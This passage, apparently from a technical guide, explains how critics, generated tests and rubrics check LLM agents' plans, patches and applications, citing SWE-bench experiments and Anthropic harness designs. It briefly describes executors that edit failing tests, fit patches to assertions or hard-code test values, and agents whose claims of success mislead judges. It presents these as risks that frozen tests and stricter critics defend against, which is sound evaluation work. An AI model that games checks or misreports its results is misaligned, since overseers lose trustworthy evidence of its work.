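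*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) turned this division of labour into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and several critics check it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is legal or the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and can be language models. A controller combines the criticisms in the next prompt, and the system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

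With VAL as the hard critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 rarely produced a workable plan in the renamed domain, so the system usually returned nothing, but any plan it did return was valid. For many applications, giving no answer is much less harmful than giving a wrong one.

The guarantee covers only what is in the validator's description of the problem. If the description leaves out a weight limit, VAL will accept a plan that breaks it. Writing a complete description is also a lot of work, and where one exists, a conventional planning program may solve the problem with far less computation than a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues think the design is mainly useful for messier problems, where each critic can certify only that a plan passes its own checks. In a travel-planning test, they turned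 constraints such as the user's budget into automatic critics. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose to about six times its baseline, which was under 1%.

They also found that language models could write many of these critics as ordinary code, so a developer can easily move up the ranking. For example, the developer can ask a model once for a function that adds up an itinerary's costs, review that function, and run it on every itinerary, instead of asking the model to judge whether each one fits the budget.

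All these results come from models far behind current ones, and newer models check plans better. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains from self-checking with a prompt that has the model reason through a plan before giving a verdict. The gains do not appear everywhere, however. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) ran four models on 50 planning tasks and checked every action against a formal description that the models could not see. Adding a critic without a validator did not improve on a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

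### When no sound validator exists

Most work has no complete specification, so a developer has to rely on weaker evidence. Tests are the next best option because they still show how the output behaves. Unlike a reader's opinion, they also leave a record that someone else can check by rerunning them.

A critic with tools can go beyond the tests by running code, searching documents or reading the state of a live system, but it has to choose to use them. In the planning experiments, agents could inspect the current state at any time without changing it, whereas a single illegal action ended the run. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and illegal actions ended most of the failed runs. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, while the best system that wrote a whole plan in advance solved 78%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that an agent could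 have done the same by retrieving the same description, planning in the same way and then carrying out the plan. A developer who knows which facts matter should therefore have the controller collect them every time and give them to the critic.

### How ExecCritic produces and freezes a test

Bug fixing is a typical case without a sound validator. The bug report describes the fault in ordinary language, and the project's existing tests rarely cover it, since otherwise somebody would have noticed. ExecCritic fills the gap with a new test, which its Test agent writes. Its Repair agent, the executor, fixes the code, and a program that Tao and colleagues call the harness runs the test. The procedure has five steps:

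1. The Test agent receives the bug report and the buggy code, but no attempted fix. It submits a test in the project's own format, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement must cite evidence for the expected result and list other readings of the report that the agent considered and rejected.
2. The harness runs the test on a clean copy of the buggy code and admits it only if it fails cleanly, meaning that the program's behaviour causes the failure and not a missing file or a broken environment. The Test agent has five attempts. If none qualifies, the system submits the Repair agent's first patch without revision.
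3. The harness freezes the admitted test, so that neither agent can change it.
4. The Repair agent writes a first patch from the bug report and the code. The harness applies the patch and the frozen test to a fresh copy of the buggy code and runs the test.
5. If the test fails, the Repair agent sees the output but not the test file. It may change only the source code, and it has at most five revisions. It can also submit a patch that still fails, if it believes the test is wrong.

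In the Django bug from the opening section, the Test agent wrote a test that expected an error for an empty list. The buggy code raised no such error, so the test failed and the harness accepted the test. The Repair agent's first patch skipped empty lists, so it failed the frozen test too. The agent could then make the test pass only by changing the code.

The write permissions matter even when the executor is not trying to cheat, because an executor that believes its patch is right may conclude in good faith that a failing test is out of date and "correct" it. Hiding the test file also makes it harder to fit the patch to a particular assertion, although error messages can reveal some of the file's lines.

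Test output can also show the executor where to look. Sphinx, a documentation tool, had a bug that split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma and garbled the text around it. The Repair agent first edited an unrelated part of the program. After the failing test showed the garbled text next to the correct text, the agent found the code responsible. A critic that only read the first patch might have suspected it was in the wrong place, but would have had to trace the bug through the program to be sure.

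Freezing the tests means that a wrong test stays wrong for the whole repair. Tao and colleagues note that some other systems update their tests as the repair proceeds, which can correct a weak test but also changes the standard for passing partway through. A developer who wants to correct weak tests but keep the standard stable could let the executor dispute a test but allow only the Test agent or a person to change it.

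### When tests make the executor worse

Tao and colleagues evaluated ExecCritic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. A patch counts as resolving an issue if it passes hidden official tests. Both agents ran on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved with tests from different sources, averaged over three repair runs. The second column shows how often each source produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix.

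| Source of tests | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the untrained agent lowered the untrained Repair agent's score by 3.9 points, while tests from GPT-5.6-sol raised it by 4.1. The executor and the rules were the same in both cases, so the tests caused the difference. In this set-up, tests begin to help somewhere between the untrained agent's 22.2% and the trained agent's 62.2%.

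The score must have fallen because tests rejected correct patches and the executor then broke them while trying to pass. When the first patch passes its test, the controller submits it, as it would have with no test. The test can therefore change the outcome only when it fails the first patch, and if that patch was already wrong, revising it cannot lower the score.

The admission rule does little to prevent this. It removes tests that pass on the buggy code, but a test with the wrong expected result will often fail on that code too, and so will a test that no program could pass. Warning the executor was not enough either. The Repair agent was told that the test "may be incomplete, over-specific, or wrong" and was allowed to submit anyway, but the score still fell.

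Training the Test agent helped because the reward depended on whether its tests judged patches correctly, not just on whether they ran. The agent first learned from 5,000 examples produced by another model, then by trial and error. It received no reward for a test that failed on the developers' fix, and the highest reward for one that also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in a sample of up to eight. A developer who cannot train a model can still use this approach to screen a Test agent before relying on it. Bugs that the team has already fixed provide both the buggy code and a correct patch, so the developer can count how many of the agent's tests distinguish the two. This check should cover each programming language in use, because results can vary widely between languages. The trained agent, which had practised only on Python, succeeded on 66.7% of Rust bugs but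 2.4% of Java bugs.

Of the 11.4-point rise from 61.2% to 72.6%, 7.1 points came from training the Repair agent and appeared without any tests. Adding the trained Test agent's tests contributed the other 4.3, but some of that gain may come from extra work alone. The full system did more than the baseline, since it wrote tests and could make up to five revisions of 40 turns each, and Tao and colleagues state that they did not match the comparison for compute. No condition let the Repair agent use the same extra budget freely without a separate test. Extra work does not explain everything, though, because the untrained Test agent also triggered revisions and the score fell.

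GPT-5.6, a stronger model, also benefited. It resolved 81.5% of the issues without tests and 85.7% with tests it had written in a separate session. The executor and the Test agent were the same model, so separation and tests to run can help even without a second model, though the same doubt about compute applies.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6's own tests added only 0.7 points (from 61.6% to 62.3%), while the official tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of each task. The median task in SWE-bench Pro has three official tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. When a request has several requirements, the developer should ask for at least one test for each.

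### What a passing test does not show

A patch can pass the official tests of SWE-bench Verified and still be wrong, even though developers wrote the tests and people screened the tasks. In one Django task, the program had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text and passed because the official test used a text password, but they would fail on a password stored as a number.

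*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to the benchmark and reran 11,041 passing patches from its 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The added tests may also reject some correct patches. For 53 tasks, the researchers had to rewrite tests that had copied details of the reference solution, and excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

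Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely with the method. UTBoost, an earlier way of adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *Probe to Generate* (2026) used a third method on ten leading agents, and their scores fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. Its tests and UTBoost's mostly caught different patches, so passing one set is little evidence that a patch would pass the other. Nobody knows the true share of wrong patches, and any one method probably finds only some of them.

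Comparing a patch with a reference solution on many inputs finds further differences, but a difference is not always an error. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing patches this way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of such studies, reports that 68 of the patches failed when the 2025 study's researchers ran all the developers' tests. On generated inputs, 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. The researchers then inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

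Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the same agent writes a feature and its tests, describes a pass as evidence that the feature and tests are consistent with each other and that the existing behaviour the suite covers still works.

A test also loses value as a final check once the executor has revised its work to pass it. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 repair tasks and generated tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. Revision therefore increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Each model produced a few more correct patches after revision, but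 the controller had less reason to trust a pass. If a pass will trigger a consequential step, such as a release, the developer should keep some tests out of the revision loop and run them once at the end.

The test harness, the program that runs the tests, can also fail. Wu and colleagues also describe an early study of automatic repair in which the patched PHP interpreter helped determine its own test results. In SWE-bench Verified, correcting the code that reads the test logs changed the results of 79 patches without any change to the tests. A harness should record which tests ran, which it skipped and what each one returned, so that a run that executed no tests does not look like a pass.

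Ordinary tests also don't detect unnecessary changes. The Repair agent that eventually fixed the Sphinx bug left its first, unrelated edit in the patch, and the patch still passed both the generated test and the official ones.

### Making tests stricter without rejecting correct work

Adding tests can only increase the number of patches that a critic rejects, and some of the rejected patches will be correct. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a bug in which a program's help text left out an option. A fix that printed the missing option solved the problem for users, but it failed because the test required an internal function to return the text instead of printing it, a requirement that was not in the bug report.

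Such false rejections can be very common. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used generated tests to filter proposed patches. Of the patches that passed, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the tests had discarded 80% of the correct patches. Filtering also does not create good patches. In an older repair system, an added check rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches that had passed their tests, yet the system correctly repaired only one more bug.

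A test that separates the buggy code from one known fix may still give the wrong result on other patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs each set of generated tests on many patches for the same issue. With the best configuration, the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix in 59.3% of tasks, but they classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9.2%. The second standard is strict, since a single error fails the task. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about the figures for ExecCritic's tests, because even the 87.8% for GPT-5.6-sol is based on only the buggy code and one correct fix.

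The best-supported way to strengthen a test suite is to try it on wrong answers that look right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests writing patches that handle only the common case, hard-code the value in the test, suppress an error or change an unrelated result, and keeping the tests that catch them. Yu and colleagues had a model generate such patches. Their first set of added tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to run lines of code that no test had reached raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. The share of code that a suite runs is a poor guide to what it will catch, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does.

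The same procedure can find tests that are too strict. Yu and colleagues also generated patches that solved the problem in a different but equivalent way, and had a model loosen any test that rejected one. This missed some overly strict tests, so the researchers still had to correct 53 tasks by hand. The method also needs a reference solution, so a developer cannot apply it directly to a new bug. It suits the permanent test suite and the entrance exam for a Test agent, which use old bugs that already have solutions.

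### A reader for what the tests miss

Because tests miss some problems, some developers add a critic that also reads the patch. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes one that Google built into its coding agent, Jules. The critic reviews each finished patch and its description before the user sees them. It flags problems but leaves the edits to Jules, then reviews each new version until it finds no more problems.

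The first example in Google's account is a patch that passes all its tests but contains a subtle logic error, which the critic flags with the comment "fails on unseen inputs". Other examples are a change that compiles but silently drops a required field, and a correct algorithm that is needlessly slow. A critic that reads the code can flag problems the tests weren't written to check, because it can compare the code with its purpose. Such a critic could also have questioned the leftover edit in the Sphinx patch.

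The first version of the Jules critic read the patch in a single pass and could not run anything, so a judgment such as "fails on unseen inputs" was a prediction. Korevec and colleagues said that they wanted later versions to use tools such as a code interpreter. Their account explains what the critic is for but gives no figures for how often it was right or how often it made Jules change correct code.

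A developer can get more from a critic of this kind by making it support its objections. If it objects that a patch fails on some input, it should have to name the input and the expected result so that the harness can run the patch on it. If the patch produces the correct result, the controller can drop the objection without sending it to the executor. If the patch fails, the executor gets a reproducible failure and the team gets a new test. Some objections will depend on a result that the request never specified, as with the 51 patches that the researchers could not classify. The critic should abstain on those, since neither another run nor another reader can supply the missing requirement.

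## Writing a stricter rubric and calibrating the critic to it

People often leave requirements out of a request because they think of them only when they see the result. In *Outcomes*, a guide to a feature of Anthropic's agent platform in which a separate critic grades an agent's work, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) argue that most of these requirements could be stated earlier. If a developer writes them into a rubric before the executor starts, the critic doesn't have to guess what the user wanted.

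### Turning a vague request into criteria

A critic without criteria can miss whole kinds of error. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models judge security reports on made-up cloud systems. The researchers had planted weaknesses in the systems, so they knew which reports were correct. When asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted every report that had missed a planted weakness, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 75% of them. With hand-written yes/no checks, the critic caught 52% of flawed reports using two checks, 74% using four and 100% using six, and it passed 96% of the correct reports each time.

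The checks have to be specific. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same feature, contrasts "The data looks good" with "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". Two people looking at the same file could disagree about the first but not the second. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, two experts applying a good criterion would independently reach the same verdict. A developer can test this by having two colleagues apply each criterion to a few outputs before any model does.

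Nowicki and Bhat worked through an example in which an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars. The executor received a list of topics, and the critic received a rubric that defined what counted as covering each one.

| Topic in the request | What the rubric required |
|---|---|
| Demand charges (fees based on peak power use) | A price per kilowatt or a share of operating cost |
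| Utilization breakeven | A threshold, as a percentage or in kilowatt-hours per day |
| Economics of a named operator | Net profit or loss from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the official filing |
| A sceptical source | At least one source arguing that the economics are unfavourable |

The critic also had to open every cited page, find the quoted words and check that they supported the claim. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a critic will approve everything unless the rubric makes it produce evidence. Without that requirement, a critic reviewing a paragraph about demand charges would only confirm that the paragraph exists.

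The critic rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges and cited a news article for the size of a company's loss. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the critic identified it as a press release filed there and rejected the draft again. The third draft cited the annual report and passed.

It probably should have failed as well. The rubric asked for the most recent report, but the accepted loss was for 2024, even though the run took place in May 2026 and American listed companies report every quarter. The quotation supporting the figure was only a table heading and didn't include the loss. The critic enforced the rubric's long rule about press releases but missed the date requirement, which was only two words. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by rubric, that each item should test exactly one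 thing.

The pass mark on a scale depends on the model that applies it, while a yes/no criterion defines what passes. When Asgari and colleagues used a general five-point scale and passed only reports with the top score, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With the six hand-written checks, all three passed at least 95.8%. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that model judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more after it dropped the middle grade of a three-grade scale. Some of that gain is automatic, because two grades leave fewer ways to disagree.

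The critic should judge each criterion in a separate call if the budget allows. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer yes/no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. They measured GPT-4o's agreement with experts on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.464 when each question had its own call and 0.167 when all the questions shared one call, because the answers in the shared call were heavily skewed towards "yes".

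Anthropic's guide also recommends letting the critic answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which the controller can record as an abstention. Nowicki and Bhat advise that the rubric define what counts as proof without prescribing a particular command, because the check may silently never run if that command is unavailable. They also advise listing what the critic should ignore, such as style, so that the loop doesn't use its rounds on it.

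### Anthropic's experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic

Rajasekaran (2026), in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes using rubrics first for web design and then for whole applications. The design work began with a question that has no testable answer, whether a page looks good, and replaced it with four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
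- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI design, fail.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Rajasekaran gave the first two criteria more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The critic also received examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's and reduced drift between rounds. It used Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser, to open and explore each page before scoring it and writing a critique. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours.

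The executor also received the criteria, and the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made its pages look more alike. Even its first drafts, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. So part of the benefit came from better instructions rather than the critic, as Huang and colleagues had found with Self-Refine. Words of praise are best left out of a shared rubric unless the developer wants the style they suggest.

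To build whole applications, Rajasekaran used three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. The specification described the product but left out detailed technical choices, because a wrong choice there would carry through all the later work. The executor then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The critic used the running application in a browser, as a user would, and also tested its database and API. It graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint failed if it missed the pass mark on any of these, so good visual design could not make up for a broken feature.

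Before each sprint, the executor proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The critic reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract for the third sprint, which covered a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. One required a tool that fills a rectangle when the user drags across it, but the critic found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. Another required a way to reorder animation frames, but the critic found that the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The executor could act on such findings without investigating further.

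Writing the contract first prevents the critic from adjusting the standard to fit what the executor built. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web coding, fixes its checklist before grading for a similar reason. But a contract between two models can still omit something the user wanted, and no person approved the contract in Rajasekaran's system. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) applies the same three roles to mathematical proofs but has the planner write the contract, so the executor doesn't help set the standard for its own work.

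### What the experiment cost, and what a newer model made unnecessary

Rajasekaran compared the three-agent system with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. By Anthropic's figures, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three-agent system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked right, but its game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system's game was playable, though the character sank into platforms and a wall blocked the way through one level.

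The comparison used one run of each system, and the person who judged the results had built the systems. It also doesn't isolate the critic, because the planner had turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints and the full system had far more time to work. A fairer test would have given a single agent the same specification and budget. Anthropic later offered a rubric with a separate critic as a product, and *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that it raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure doesn't separate the rubric's effect from the critic's.

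Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the system. Removing many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out by then and could build an application without dividing the work into sprints, so Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the critic to the end of the build. The planner stayed because the executor built fewer features without it.

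With the newer model, the critic became unnecessary on tasks that the executor handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a run that built a music-production program in about four hours for $124, the critic found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear. A developer who changes the executor's model should therefore test again whether the critic is worth its cost. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

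### Calibrating a lenient critic

Moving the judgement to a separate agent did not make it strict. In Rajasekaran's early runs, the critic found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases.

Other studies have found the same leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of agents that operate computers. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted failed runs that ended with a claim of success. This is another reason to withhold the executor's commentary. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid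 feedback.

Rajasekaran made the critic stricter with a simple procedure:

1. Read the critic's logs from a run.
2. Find judgements that differ from a person's.
3. Revise the critic's prompt to address them.
4. Run it again and repeat.

This took several rounds. The tuned critic still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features, but Rajasekaran considered its grading reasonable.

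Reading the critic's logs helps the developer tell apart two failures that lead to the same wrong approval. If the critic never tried the broken feature, the rubric should require it to. If the critic found the fault but excused it, more testing won't help, and the rubric should instead state that any confirmed breach of a criterion fails that criterion. The person whose judgements the critic is tuned to match should know what users need, because the critic will also learn that person's mistakes. The developer should keep some judged examples out of the tuning to check whether the new prompt works on cases it was not written for.

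Telling the critic to be strict achieves less. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) graded 671 web-development tasks with checklists that averaged 25.9 items. A stricter prompt lowered the scores but left the ranking of the eight competing models unchanged. It also made the critic little better at telling good work from bad. The critic's agreement with people on individual comparisons rose by only one or two percentage points, to 41.4% with one judge model and 36.1% with another.

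### Whether rubrics bring critics closer to experts

Explicit rubrics usually improve a model's agreement with experts. In *iRULER* (2026), agreement between a model's total scores for writing and those of two English tutors was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one, where 1 is perfect agreement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixed the interpretation of each criterion in advance and tied scores to passages in the text, which improved agreement with human scores in most of its settings. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning with criteria written by experts, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This shows that such rubrics can work, but *PRBench* did not test the models without the criteria, so it does not show how much they add.

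A rubric can help people much more than it helps models. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two web pages better met a request. A rubric raised the annotators' agreement with each other from 65% to 92%. Models comparing similar pairs did about as well without a rubric as with one, and the best agreed with the experts 70% of the time. But when models graded one page at a time, yes/no rubrics worked much better than five-point scales. Grading a single page is closer to a critic's job, since a critic usually has only one output to judge.

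Splitting a judgement into criteria can also lose information. Huynh and colleagues found that examples, context and separate calls mostly improved agreement with people. But on the instruction-following task, GPT-4o agreed with experts more when it gave one overall score (0.536) than when it answered separate questions (0.464). The separate answers counted equally, whereas an expert giving an overall score can treat one failure as more serious than another. A developer can allow for this by marking some criteria as essential and having the controller reject an output only when it fails one of them.

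Some critics barely use the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations without changing the conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did with a Gemma model and 32.2% with a Llama model. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, but faulty criteria are unlikely to explain rates this low. A critic that gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite is not applying the criterion, and this test is easy to run on any critic.

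Agreement between critics is a poor substitute for agreement with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. The clearer wording gave the judges a shared reading of the rubric, but the procedure did nothing to match that reading to the experts'. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

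### When the rubric asks for more than the task

Suppose the task is to list weaknesses, and a report correctly identifies a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read. If a criterion asks whether the report recommends disabling anonymous access, the critic will reject the report for omitting advice the task didn't ask for. Asgari and colleagues found many criteria like this when they had Opus write rubrics for the security task. The generated rubrics passed 2% to 8% of correct reports, while hand-written ones passed 96% to 98%. Both kinds caught every flawed report, so a developer who tested them only on flawed work would have seen no difference between them.

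Small errors in the criteria also add up. If an output must pass $n$ criteria and each wrongly rejects a share $p$ of correct outputs independently, the share of correct outputs that pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If ten criteria each wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, and their errors are independent, a correct output has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of passing them all, even though each criterion looks reasonable on its own. Allowing one failed criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed one generated rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%. But this rule also accepts any faulty output that only one criterion rejects.

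Nowicki and Bhat argue that a critic that is too strict leads to an extra round, whereas one that is too lenient leaves the bad version in place. This is true only if the executor can meet the extra demand without harming the work. If no correct output meets a criterion, the loop runs until its limit or the executor adds things nobody wanted.

A critic can also be too strict, sometimes because it applies criteria too literally. Anthropic's guide to testing agents describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, so rigid grading explains only part of the increase. In *WebDevJudge*, model judges rejected a page because a rating row said "Presentation" where the rubric said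 "Demonstration", although people judged the rows equivalent. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found model judges stricter than experts on whether research plans met their criteria, probably because the judges treated partly met criteria differently.

A critic that operates a browser can wrongly reject work because it cannot use the program properly. Li and colleagues tested this on 502 checks of web features. A browser-operating agent recognised 70.3% of the features that worked, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4.1 reading the code. However, 82.4% of the features that the agent passed did work, compared with 72.1% of those that GPT-4.1 passed. If such a critic cannot complete an action, it should abstain unless it has evidence that the program is at fault.

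The best remedy in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues was a small set of labelled examples. They showed Opus a set of 36 reports, each marked pass or fail, alongside the critic's verdicts under the generated rubric. After Opus revised the rubric once, the critic passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and still caught every flawed report it had caught before. Having Opus write its own test reports did not help, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard as the rubric. The critic's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of those 72 test reports, but it still rejected 94% of correct work.

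Asking a model to improve a rubric without labels can make the rubric worse. Over four rounds, Opus added requirements for advice to the hand-written rubric, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one trial and 11.1% in another. Opus also deleted a check for any other real weakness from the rubric corrected with labels, because the check seemed vague. The critic had caught every omission that the rubric's author had not anticipated, but after the deletion it caught at most a quarter of them. All the models in this study were Claude models and the security reports were artificial, but the rubrics also became stricter under self-review on two public datasets with human labels.

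Labelled examples also show which criteria to remove. For each correct output that the critic rejects, Asgari and colleagues divide one unit of blame equally among the criteria it failed, and for each flawed output they divide one unit of credit the same way. A criterion should stay if it is the only one to catch some flawed output. If it has blame and other criteria catch every flawed output that it catches, the developer can delete it without missing any more flawed outputs in the sample. The developer needs to recalculate blame and credit after each deletion, because two criteria may catch the same flaw and removing both would let it through. A criterion with no credit may still guard against a fault too rare to appear in the sample, so Asgari and colleagues recommend blocking automatic changes to criteria that came from people or labelled examples.

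## Measuring how the critic fails

A critic that rejects everything will catch every wrong output, and the rubrics that Opus generated for Asgari and colleagues came close to rejecting everything. Measuring a critic therefore requires at least two figures: the share of wrong outputs it accepts and the share of right outputs it rejects. The chance that a rejection is correct also depends on how often the executor is wrong.

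### What a rejection is worth

Suppose an executor writes 1,000 patches and 300 of them are wrong. The critic catches 80% of the wrong patches, so its false acceptance rate is 20%. Its false rejection rate is 10%, and it never abstains. It rejects 240 wrong patches and 70 right ones, so 77.4% of its rejections are correct. It accepts 690 patches, of which 60 (8.7%) are wrong.

Now suppose the team switches to a better executor that gets only 50 of 1,000 patches wrong, while the critic keeps the same error rates.

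| | 300 wrong patches | 50 wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches rejected | 240 | 40 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Right patches rejected | 70 | 95 |
| Right patches accepted | 630 | 855 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 77.4% | 29.6% |
| Share of accepted patches that are wrong | 8.7% | 1.2% |

The critic is as good as before, but most of its rejections are now mistakes because it checks fewer wrong patches and more correct ones.

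The share of outputs that are wrong before the critic sees them is the base rate. If the base rate is $b$, and the critic rejects a share $c$ of wrong outputs and a share $f$ of right ones, the share of its rejections that are justified is

$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

Half of this critic's rejections are justified when the base rate is 11.1%, and fewer are justified when it is lower. To keep 77.4% of rejections justified at a base rate of 5%, the team would have to cut the false rejection rate from 10% to about 1.2%.

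Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. On the better executor's patches, the critic gives the correct verdict 89.5% of the time, but a critic that accepted everything would score 95%. The share of wrong outputs in the test set can also mislead. If half the test outputs were wrong, 88.9% of this critic's rejections would be justified, three times the share the team would see in use.

A developer should apply the formula to the two error rates from the test set and the base rate from the executor's real work. This assumes that the new executor makes the same kinds of mistakes as the old one. The new executor's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, so the critic may well catch fewer than 80% of them.

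### How to test a critic

A basic test has six steps:

1. Collect outputs that the executor really produced, and have people label each one right or wrong and note the type of error.
2. Plant known errors in copies of right outputs, to cover types that are too rare to appear in the sample.
3. Keep the unaltered right outputs in the test set.
4. Run the critic on every output at least three times, in fresh sessions, with the same prompt and evidence it will have in use.
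5. For each type of error, count the false acceptances, the abstentions and how often the runs agreed. For right outputs, count the false rejections, the abstentions and the agreement.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the executor, the critic or the rubric.

Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue, on the grounds that early changes to a system have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. A test of this size will reveal a badly broken critic, but it gives only rough error rates. If a critic catches 40 of 50 wrong patches and rejects five of 50 right ones, the 95% confidence intervals run from 67% to 89% for the catch rate and from 4% to 21% for the false rejection rate. Even if the catch rate were exactly 80%, that second interval means that between 16% and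 49% of the critic's rejections could be justified with the better executor. Testing 500 right patches would narrow the interval for a 10% false rejection rate to between 8% and 13%. Right outputs are often easier to collect than wrong ones, because a team can use patches that have run for months without trouble.

The test also needs correct outputs, because the team will tune the critic to do well on it. Anthropic's guide warns that testing only the cases where a behaviour should occur leads a team to optimise for those cases alone. A critic tuned only on wrong outputs will drift towards rejecting everything. The guide also recommends creating a reference solution for each task, meaning a known working output that passes every check. If the critic rejects the reference solution, the team has found a false rejection or a mistake in the rubric before running any executor.

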